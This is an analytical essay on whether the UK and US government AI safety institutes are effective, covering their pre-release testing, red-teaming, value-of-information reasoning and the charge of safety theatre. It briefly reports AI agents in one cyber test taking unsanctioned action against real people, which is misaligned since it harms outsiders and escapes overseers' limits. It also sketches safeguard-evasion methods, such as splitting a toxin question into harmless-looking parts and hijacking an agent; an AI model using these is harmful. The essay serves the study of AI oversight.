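# Judging the Effectiveness of Government AI Safety Institutes

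## What AI safety institutes do and what success would mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK and the US founded the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. About ten other governments have since set up their own or joined the network that links them. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called developers, train and release these models. Nearly all the public evidence on whether the institutes do any good concerns the British and American ones.

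*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding case for the institute, argues that although developers may study the safety of their own systems, they do so with "no common standard in quality or consistency", and that only a government can run some evaluations. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. This mission concerns gaining knowledge and leaves open what anyone does with it, and much of the later argument over the institutes starts from that open question.

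### The UK institute and the US centre

The UK institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce the government formed in April 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, to mark a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. By its own account it has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for grants, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, whose core functions are now part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move brought the institute closer to the head of government but gave it no new powers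 over developers.

Ministers describe the institute as the start of something larger. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, as a precedent for building expertise inside the state. The precedent fits only in part, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and the institute has none.

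The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess the models of foreign adversaries, and help industry write voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. The UK institute's stated mission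 includes no similar task, but any assessment of the US centre against its own goals would have to cover it.

The US centre is much smaller than the UK institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, also counts half of a two-year loan and puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million. On that basis, the UK institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The centre has also lacked a steady leader. The administration removed one director within days of his appointment in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that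 three senior officials would move to the White House. By November, according to ABC News, officials at the centre had been asked to report there informally.

Other governments have given similar names to bodies that do different work. The EU AI Office, which belongs to the same international network, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Canada's institute, with CA$50 million over five years, puts much of its effort into funding research through partners such as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Japan's, with a staff of about 23, has mainly written guidance on how to evaluate models. Judging all of these by one standard would make little sense, because the EU office could fail by not using its powers, while a body that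 writes guidance could fail only if nobody follows it. The question of whether testing itself reduces risk applies most directly to the UK institute and the US centre.

### How a test runs

Both bodies do pre-deployment testing, which means they test a model before its developer releases it. They depend on voluntary access, so a developer may refuse without breaking a law. The US centre has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The UK institute has its own arrangements with several of the same companies, and its access was interrupted in 2026.

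*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, is the fullest public description of the procedure. The institute picks models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of training computation as a rough guide. Before staff start working with a model, they write down the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, because a release date may be close and leave little time to reconsider them. For comparison, they run the same tasks on people or on models already in public use.

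The next step is getting access to the model. Ordinary users get a version with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. The institute asks for a version without the refusal training, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. Testers can then measure separately what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. They need both measurements because a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may be unable to explain it, or may do so once a user finds the right wording.

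Testing starts with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. In some, the model answers questions and another model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools for a task such as finding a string of text hidden in a target computer system. If the results show a worrying rise over earlier models, staff spend another week or two testing by hand, looking for abilities the automated tests missed and devising new attacks on the safeguards. The plan allows several weeks for the most serious cases. Specialists in fields such as chemistry probe the model at length (red teaming), and the institute may run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute described this sequence as a pilot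 and an ideal, so an actual test may well have been shorter.

The AI Security Institute itself judged the science too immature for anyone to declare a model safe based on such tests, and admitted that it was far from able to draw out everything a determined user could get from a model. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of technology, points out that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override safety features. Test results from an early version may therefore not hold for the version released to the public.

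After a test, an institute sends its findings first to the developer, ideally in time to fix problems before release. It also shares them with other parts of government and publishes a selection. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists national security partners and foreign counterparts among the recipients and says the findings inform policy. The findings are not binding. The trade association techUK (2024) described the tests as early warnings from a body that is not a regulator, and said the developer decides whether to release the model. Transformer observes that no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed the US centre. The same article reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, but a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared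 in July on the AI Security Institute's list of publications.

### From a finding to a harm avoided

Suppose that, two weeks before a model's release, a tester discovers that a user can get past its refusals by splitting a forbidden question about a toxin into a dozen innocent-looking ones. The tester's salary, the computing time and the access to the model are inputs. The written finding, with a working demonstration, is an output, meaning anything an institute produces, including reports and software tools. The developer reads the finding and retrains its filter, and the trick fails on a second attempt. That repair is an outcome, meaning something that others do differently because of an output. The work reduces harm only months later, when someone who means to poison a person tries the same trick on the released model, fails and gives up.

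Safety institutes' budgets are mostly public, and so are many of their outputs. The AI Security Institute lists nearly a hundred posts between February 2024 and October 2026, covering model tests, free software for evaluators, research grants and reports on its own accidents. There is less evidence of outcomes, for which outsiders must largely rely on what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI has written of "real-world security improvements" that followed from work with the US and UK governments, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* gives a similar account. These companies are the best available sources because they know what they changed, but they also benefit from being seen to cooperate. Evidence of prevented harm is scarcer still, since no one reports cases such as a would-be poisoner giving up.

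It is also hard to judge the institutes from statistics on harm. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, so a rule that prevents a tenth of those deaths soon shows up in the figures. The harms that the institutes worry about most, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, are rare or have never happened. If, hypothetically, an institute cut the chance of such an attack from 1% a year to 0.5%, that would be a major success. Yet the chance of three years without an attack would rise only from about 97% to 98.5%, so an observer could learn almost nothing from three such years about whether the institute had reduced the risk. It would take nearly 140 years without an attack to double the odds that it had.

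There is no good comparison group for judging the institutes' effect. The institutes choose to test the models they expect to be most capable, so a tested model may be more dangerous than an untested one for reasons unrelated to the test. Comparing countries works no better, because a developer that fixes a flaw after a warning from the UK institute also fixes it for users in Brazil.

Developers employ their own testers, and academics and private firms also attack the models that the institutes test. Credit for even a single repair can be hard to divide. NIST described security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic as a result of the US centre's work, but added that the centre had done that work with the UK institute.

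An institute's effectiveness therefore depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A count of flaws found doesn't measure this. If the developer's own staff would have caught the toxin trick the following week, still before release, the institute's finding made no difference to users. If they would have caught it three months after release, the finding provided three months of protection, provided that nobody could have used a different trick or a different model in the meantime. Evaluators can only estimate these alternatives because they never happened.

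An institute's findings can also understate its effect. A developer that expects outside scrutiny may put more work into its safeguards before testing begins, and the AI Security Institute lists this incentive as one benefit of independent evaluation. In that case, the institute would have its largest effect on models in which it found nothing. An institute can also do harm if a test falsely reassures people or if the testing itself goes wrong. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

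An institute can also succeed by improving government decisions. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes two purposes for the institute's work with developers, which are to help them strengthen their systems and to equip governments with an understanding of the risks. A finding that leads to no repair may still have informational value, measured by the government decisions it improves. A test might show that a feared ability is absent, sparing a minister a pointless restriction, or that it will probably arrive within a year, giving hospitals time to prepare. The counterfactual problem is milder here, because decisions leave written records and officials can explain their reasons, but a minister who cites an institute's report may have decided before reading it.

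### Where the disagreement lies

Defenders say the institutes find dangerous flaws that developers miss and give governments knowledge they could not get elsewhere. Some critics call the work safety theatre, which appears to protect people without reducing risk, because the testers depend on companies' goodwill and cannot stop a release. Others think the institutes are unnecessary because developers and existing agencies can do the job. Still others see them as captured by an ideology that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of ordinary harms.

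This dispute is partly about values, such as how much a government should spend to guard against a disaster that may never come. Much of it is about facts, including whether testing has led to fixes that would not otherwise have come in time, and whether the tests happen early enough and measure abilities well enough to be worth acting on. Other factual questions are whether the tests have changed decisions by ministers and officials, whether the institutes' methods have been adopted in laws and standards, and how much of this parliaments, auditors and the public can check.

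## The case for the institutes

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the UK institute "highly effective" on three grounds. The institute's staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, safety non-profits around the world use its software, and it has drawn technical talent into government on lower pay than the private sector offers. The paper cites government documents for all three, two of them from the institute or the department that used to house it. Vulnerabilities found are an output and new recruits are an input, so neither shows that the institute is effective without a reason to think that finding flaws or employing experts leaves the public better off.

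Defenders of the institutes make two arguments, either of which could hold without the other. The first is that outside testers find flaws that the developer missed, the developer fixes them, and the public gets a safer product. The second is that the institutes help ministers understand frontier AI and so make better decisions about it, even if the institutes cannot compel anyone to do anything.

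### Finding what developers miss

The argument about models assumes that a developer's own testing misses dangerous flaws, and developers concede this. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it "spot issues we might otherwise miss". In one case it describes, staff at the US centre found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. At first they thought other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but when they combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. Finding it took people who knew both conventional computer security and machine learning, which suggests why a competent in-house team might miss such a flaw.

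A company that considers only its own losses will stop looking for flaws too early, even if its staff are conscientious. It has good reasons to look, since a scandal can drive away customers, but a month's delay costs it a month of sales, while a breach of a hospital network mostly harms other people. An official tester loses nothing when a launch is delayed. The UK government made a similar argument in 2023, when it called for evaluations independent of commercial pressure and pointed out that nobody outside the companies could verify the results of the companies' own tests.

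Defenders add that government testers have knowledge that other outside testers lack. Anthropic credits them with expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). There are far more ways to misuse a model than anyone can test, so it helps to know which ones real attackers would try.

Testing helps only if the testers can see enough of the system. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave testers a record of known vulnerabilities and the scores that its filters assigned to each message. With the scores, a tester whose attack fails can tell whether a change of wording brought it closer to success. This access makes testing faster, but as OpenAI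 points out, real attackers have neither the inside information nor the immunity from bans, so they would have had much more trouble finding some of the flaws that the testers found. Fixing a flaw that only a privileged tester could find protects the public less than fixing one that real attackers could find, so the number of flaws found overstates the benefit.

The last premise is that developers fix the flaws testers find, and do so before release. From May 2025, the UK institute repeatedly attacked an OpenAI prototype, which OpenAI strengthened between attacks, and the two met about once a week. After one attack on its filters, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the single flaw, which should also stop similar attacks that nobody has tried yet. Some repairs came only after release. The US centre's staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but they attacked the version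 already on sale. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but its customers were exposed until then. Anthropic reports that government testers found flaws in its safeguards both before and after release.

Some defenders of the institutes claim more for them than the developers do. Marta Granados Hernández writes in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article for the American think tank CEPA, that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. OpenAI describes more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, some of which led to changes in the product, but does not say that it fixed them all before launch. A weakness in a safeguard also does not mean that the model could have helped anyone build a weapon.

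### Knowing more before deciding

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued for government monitoring before the institutes existed, two years before the summit at Bletchley Park. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he had a stake in how governments would treat developers.

Whittlestone and Clark start from the premise that governments have to make decisions about AI whether or not they understand it. Governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic counts, but they had no regular measurements of AI and relied on occasional meetings with experts, while the companies knew far more. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if this gap widened, new products would surprise ministers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Howell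 (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that regulated firms always know more than their overseers, but with AI even the developers are still learning what they have built. If so, asking the companies isn't enough, and someone has to run experiments.

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They want governments to do much of this work themselves, for three reasons. Staff who work near policymakers will measure what policymakers need to know, the civil service will gain people who can advise on other fast-moving technologies, and a government that owns its tools can reuse them and depend less on outsiders. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*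 (2024), its then chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Within a year the institute had more than 30.

Unlike the institutes, Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal would have governments test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal information. An institute that lost its early access could still do most of what they proposed by testing each model on the day it went on sale. The government would still learn what the tests showed, but with some weeks' less warning.

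The institute's directors and chief technology officer make a similar case. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* (November 2024) that its evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) describes briefings and exercises in which staff helped national security officials and other departments plan for abilities that models did not yet have. One would expect the institute's leaders to think it useful, so it counts for more that some of its critics accept the premise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) recommends that government monitor AI to inform policy, as it already monitors other sectors. The organisation later criticised the UK institute for not providing assurance that models are safe. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2023 that a government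 cannot oversee frontier AI until it knows where and how companies are developing it.

### What a test is worth

In decision theory, the value of such knowledge is the difference between how well someone would choose with it and how well they would choose without it. Officials faced a choice in 2026 that can serve as an example, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release and the UK institute tested the model's ability to break into computer networks. The numbers below are invented.

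Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model can breach well-defended networks. They can issue a public warning, which costs 10 in emergency work by everyone who heeds it. If the model has this ability, a breach will follow, costing 100 without a warning and 30 with one. Otherwise, there will be no breach.

| What officials do | Cost if the model can breach (20%) | Cost if it cannot (80%) | Expected cost |
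|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Stay silent | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Run a perfect test, then warn only if it can | 40 | 0 | 8 |

Without a test, the best choice is to warn, at an expected cost of 16. A perfect test lowers the expected cost to 8. The test is therefore worth 8, and officials should buy it at any lower price.

Whether a test prevents harm or overreaction depends on what the government would have done without it. Here, officials would have warned anyway, so the test does not reduce the damage from breaches, which averages 6 with or without it. It saves the cost of needless warnings, which officials would otherwise issue for four models in every five. Someone who judged the testers by the number or cost of breaches would conclude that they had achieved nothing. If officials had instead put the chance at 10%, they would have stayed silent, at an expected cost of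 10. A perfect test would have cut that to 4 by limiting the damage from breaches.

The test is worth nothing if the government would do the same whatever the result. A minister who always warns to avoid blame gains nothing from it, nor does one who never warns for fear of offending an ally. Errors also reduce its value. In the 20% case, if the test raises no false alarms but misses half of the dangerous models, its value falls from 8 to 2. If it catches fewer than a third of them, its value is zero, because a clean result leaves so much doubt that officials should warn anyway.

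### If others already publish the information

A minister could find much of this information elsewhere. Developers publish test results alongside new models. Outside government, METR, a research institute in California, tests whether models can copy themselves and operate without human help, and Apollo Research, a company in London, tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* describes a lighter alternative to a testing institute, in which developers voluntarily report their own evaluations and use of computing power to a government office.

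This objection has grown stronger since 2023, when hardly anyone outside the companies was evaluating the most advanced models. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, reports that California and New York now have laws on disclosing frontier risks and that Illinois has added independent verification. He nevertheless wants a stronger US centre and wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced models, because no state has the same expertise, resources and access to classified systems.

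The most common reply is that governments have secret information. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (UK government, 2026), the minister told a cybersecurity industry audience that government has classified intelligence that industry cannot replicate. CEPA's article makes the same point about the institutes. The reply works for cyber-attacks and for biological and chemical weapons, where a tester may need to know what hostile groups are attempting. It is much weaker for the questions METR and Apollo specialise in. It also shows only that some part of the state should do the testing, and that could be an intelligence agency rather than an institute.

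Defenders' better reply, which doesn't depend on secrets, is that government staff can work on the questions ministers need answered. Researchers who publish evaluations choose their own questions. A minister may need to know something else within days, such as whether a new model could get into the control systems of a particular water company. Staff inside government can run that test, or at least explain why nobody can answer the question yet. They can also judge whether a developer's report supports its conclusions, which takes much the same skill as writing one. Whittlestone and Clark wanted this close connection between measurement and policy. They also warned that if governments left the work to others, companies would fund measuring bodies that suited their own commercial interests.

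### If knowledge without power is idle

Other critics accept that the institutes learn things but doubt that it matters. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the UK institute's "invaluable work" but warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

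Defenders answer that the institute advises a government that has the power it lacks. In the invented example, officials warn the owners of networks without needing any developer's permission. Whittlestone and Clark give a similar example, in which a government sees AI-assisted attacks advancing quickly and can respond by spending more on cyber-defence. A government can also legislate. Narayan adds that Britain's factory laws achieved little before the inspectorate existed, because the state could not enforce them. This history does not show how much inspectors can achieve without laws.

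A published finding can also be enough to make a company change its product. Whittlestone and Clark cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 project in which two researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM, one of the companies tested, updated its system in response, although no law required it to. The researchers had built on a dataset and a method from NIST, so government measurement work helped make their audit possible. But the audit publicly embarrassed the companies over a defect that their own customers would notice, whereas the institutes report many of their findings privately, and few customers would switch chatbots over the risk that theirs might help a terrorist.

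Whittlestone and Clark recognised that their argument could fail if a government created a measuring body with no connection to decision-makers, which would then produce information nobody had asked for. They advised starting with small projects, each for a named official with a clear question. The UK institute's directors can address the prime minister directly, and on 30 November 2026 they published a letter to him titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. But a finding that is ignored has no value, however senior its reader.

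### Why some defenders want cooperation to stay voluntary

Some defenders go further and treat the institutes' lack of power as an advantage. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute that drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends making the UK institute an independent body in law but never a regulator. It argues that regulatory powers would undermine the institute's position as a trusted technical authority, and that independence from political control would protect its working relationship with industry.

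Developers have given the institutes material such as Anthropic's record of known vulnerabilities. A company that expected such documents to be used in an enforcement case would have reason to send them through its lawyers first and to supply only what the law required. An institute with no power to punish might therefore see more than a regulator that can demand documents. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Two developers were candid with bodies that could not fine them, which doesn't show how candid they would have been with bodies that could. The EU AI Office does have enforcement powers, so comparing what the same companies give to it and to the institutes would test the claim directly.

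The Tony Blair Institute also defends only part of the present system. It supports binding duties on well-resourced developers to manage and report risks, enforced by someone other than the testers. Its model is the National Data Guardian, who is legally independent and issues guidance on health data, but leaves regulation to the Information Commissioner's Office. Under this arrangement, the law could guarantee testers access to models without making them enforce the rules. Ilott and Leung, leaders of the safety institute, wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, and that this would help give it the power and independence it needed. Two years later, it still has no legal right of access to models.

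Events in autumn 2026 showed the weakness of relying on goodwill. In September, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Anthropic withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review comes too late for a developer to change the safeguards before launch. Years of trust between testers and developers did not prevent this, because the pressure came from a third party. A British law might not have either, since most of the advanced models come from companies based in the US and China, beyond British jurisdiction, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

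Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise the institute but conclude that it can no longer count on early access and should build up work that depends less on such access. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and that it research ways to verify claims about AI systems and to trace what AI agents do.

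## The charge of safety theatre

Most critics who call the institutes' work safety theatre think it only looks like protection, and want governments to do more about AI. They agree with the institutes' defenders that the technology is dangerous, but disagree about whether testing models at developers' invitation makes it less so. They often combine three claims, though a person could accept any one and reject the other two. The first is that an institute that cannot stop a release protects nobody. The second is that testing a model on its own reveals little about the products people use. The third is that an institute that relies on developers for access, staff and goodwill will soften what it says, while lending those developers credibility.

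The fullest version of the case is *Safety first?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in May 2024, when the UK institute was six months old. Much of the evidence behind it appeared that July in *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of how companies and outsiders evaluate models. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 people: four from developers, four from independent evaluators, and the rest mostly academics. They found that tests are useful for exploring what a model can do but cannot establish on their own that it is safe.

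The interviews took place before the UK institute had published much, so the study is better evidence about the state of testing in early 2024 than about the institute's record. Its conclusions were also milder than the charge of "theatre". Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, called evaluations "worth investing in" as part of a broader set of tools, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

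### No power to stop a release

The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI with medicines. Drug companies help to design the measures used in clinical trials, but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. An AI developer decides for itself whether to release its product. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

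Ritchie's 2026 article *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which calls for a British regulator, likens the UK institute to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or fire exits. The institute examined the dangerous abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the British government had no formal say in which businesses Anthropic gave early access to the model to prepare their defences. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

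The word "theatre" would be fair only if developers ignored the institutes' findings or fixed only what they would have fixed anyway, and if nobody else could act on the findings. Defenders can point to the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, and to governments' ability to warn the owners of vulnerable networks. People interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute study said companies respond to evaluations in several ways, including retraining a model, adding filters and restricting access. Three mentioned that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to test it and add safeguards. But the researchers also found that results pointing to serious risks rarely slow development or release by much.

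Both observations make sense given how much companies stand to lose by acting. Retraining a filter takes a few days, while abandoning a model could waste a year's work and lose customers to a rival. Under a voluntary system, companies will often retrain the filter but probably won't abandon the model. The critics are therefore wrong about ordinary flaws, and most persuasive about a model so dangerous that no available repair would make it fit for release. Some interviewees doubted that a company would ever halt a project because of its own test results, and expected a delay at most.

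A power to block releases would require more reliable tests than now exist. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees said that evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. The researchers ranked three official uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time: exploring risks first, investigating a particular company second, and licensing models last. They acknowledged that false alarms could restrict acceptably safe systems. Companies would also have more reason to cheat if a release depended on passing. The study gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software that cheated on emissions tests that cars were legally required to pass.

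The Ada Lovelace Institute's answer is to keep some tests secret and make developers prove that their models are safe. Under its proposed approval system, a company would submit its own results along with outside audits, and no single test would be decisive. Officials could refuse a model because the evidence was too weak, without having to demonstrate a danger themselves. This is a coherent reason to want the power of refusal before the science is mature, though some harmless products would reach the public late.

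Geography also limits the power. If somebody abroad uses an American model to make a virus, a British ban on the model won't keep the virus out. Ritchie accepts this but thinks critics of regulation overstate it, because many harms are local. A regulator could keep out a model that users can easily draw into sexual conversations with children, whatever other countries allow. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that a market of nearly 70 million people gives Britain some leverage over developers.

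Some campaigners think that a power over releases would come too late. In *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, because it regards them as a threat to human survival. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the US and the UK that would do this. More than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister to back a ban, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If a model could escape its developer's control during training, a test shortly before release would not prevent that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also counts weak controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased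 models among its ten gaps.

The UK institute's founders did not present testing as complete protection. In 2023 the UK government called a better understanding of the risks "the first step", which would then inform a regulatory framework. The institute was set up to do the first part of that plan, so it would have been unfair in 2024 to call it theatre because the framework did not yet exist. That defence gets weaker each year the framework fails to appear. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government presenting itself as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. If ministers never introduce the framework, the critics' charge of theatre will fit the government's policy as a whole, however good the testers are.

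### Bare models and finished products

People usually use a model as part of a product, such as a chatbot, hiring tool or medical assistant, in which a company has combined it with instructions, data, filters and other software. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which the public gets a different version of a model from the one an institute tested. This can happen unintentionally, because companies keep adjusting their products after launch.

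It also argues that safety depends on the setting. Engineers who test a car engine know roughly how people will use it, but the same language model may summarise legal documents for one person and talk to a suicidal teenager the same day. Six interviewees in the Ada Lovelace Institute study said it was hard to tell what a test result meant for a model's behaviour in the real world. For example, a test for openly racist answers can miss a model that judges people by their dialect. Twelve interviewees said that the people most likely to be affected by a system rarely help design the tests. Outside testers also usually couldn't inspect a model's training data, which might reveal abilities they hadn't thought to look for.

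This makes the testing theatre only if the harms that the institutes study depend mainly on the finished product, or if the institutes present a test of a model as an assessment of every product built from it. The first condition holds only for some harms. If a poisoner wants to make a toxin, the danger depends mostly on whether the model can provide instructions and whether anything prevents it from doing so. Putting the same model inside a shopping assistant does not improve its ability in chemistry. A test with the safeguards switched off is then more informative than a test of the shopping assistant, because it shows what a user might obtain from the model if the safeguards failed.

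The setting matters far more for unfair decisions about welfare benefits. The result depends on the records the system receives, the wording of the rules and whether a caseworker reads the recommendation before acting on it. Testers could spend a month examining the model alone and learn little about these factors.

Even for toxins and cyber-attacks, an alarming result is more reliable than a reassuring one. A company may give the model new tools or train it further on specialised material, adding abilities it lacked when the institute tested it. Retesting after big changes would help but would require continued access and more staff.

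The criticism is therefore more damaging to a body that promises "AI safety" in general than to one that concentrates on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, as the UK institute now does. The institutes also test more than models alone. The US centre attacked ChatGPT Agent as customers were using it, and the UK institute has spent months on developers' safeguards. Ritchie, who shares the critics' wish for binding rules, thinks the model is sometimes the right place to intervene. For example, a government that wants chatbots to resist users' attempts to get round their refusals can ask a handful of developers, who have the expertise, rather than thousands of companies that merely build on their models.

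Someone still has to test the products. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to do this with sector regulators, perhaps starting with Red Box, an AI tool the government was trying out. It also asked for legal powers to obtain models, training data and documents, and to block or withdraw unsafe products. It warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above the UK institute's budget, and suggested that industry levies might have to pay for the work.

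Two years later the gap seems to remain, at least in public services. A newer study by the same organisation found limited evidence that current ways of checking AI systems work, and found that companies and public bodies are still relied on to assess themselves, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

### Whether dependence softens the findings

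The AI Security Institute describes part of its work as testing leading systems before release and "collaborating with top AI companies" to make them safer. Defenders see no conflict between these roles, since a tester who works closely with a developer can get flaws fixed quickly. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to oversee. This can happen without bribery if officials depend on a company for information, share its staff's training and outlook, or hope to work there one day. Because the institutes make no rules, capture would show up in which tests they choose, how they word the results and what they leave unpublished.

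The Ada Lovelace Institute study found that outsiders' access to models often depended on their relationship with the company, which one interviewee thought could compromise their independence. Evaluation firms that need repeat business have a motive to soften bad findings, and a developer might choose the evaluator most likely to judge it favourably. A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, so the commercial motive largely disappears. But it still needs developers to give it access to their next models, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already declined to submit one. It is harder to establish whether fear of a refusal changes what testers write.

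Research on audits, a broader category than the institutes' tests, is mixed. The Ada Lovelace Institute finds that independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than companies' own teams, but that firms have long used audits for regulatory arbitrage, submitting to light scrutiny to avoid heavier scrutiny. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry's power, warns that audits can entrench this power and distract from more structural remedies. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) calls the current approach to developing standards for AI audits harmful. This research makes softened findings plausible, but it does not document a case at an AI safety institute.

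Testers might drop or weaken a finding because they fear losing access to a developer's models. An auditor could look for this by comparing what an institute told the developer in private with what it published. Outsiders cannot make that comparison, because the institutes publish only some of their results. Outsiders could compare an institute's reports on developers that cooperate with its reports on those that don't, but a less critical report might mean only that the model was safer.

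Ritchie observes that developers get a useful free service from the UK institute, and that its evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's capabilities as much as its risks. A report that a model can break into computer networks does advertise the model, but the people defending those networks need the same information, so the emphasis is weak evidence of capture.

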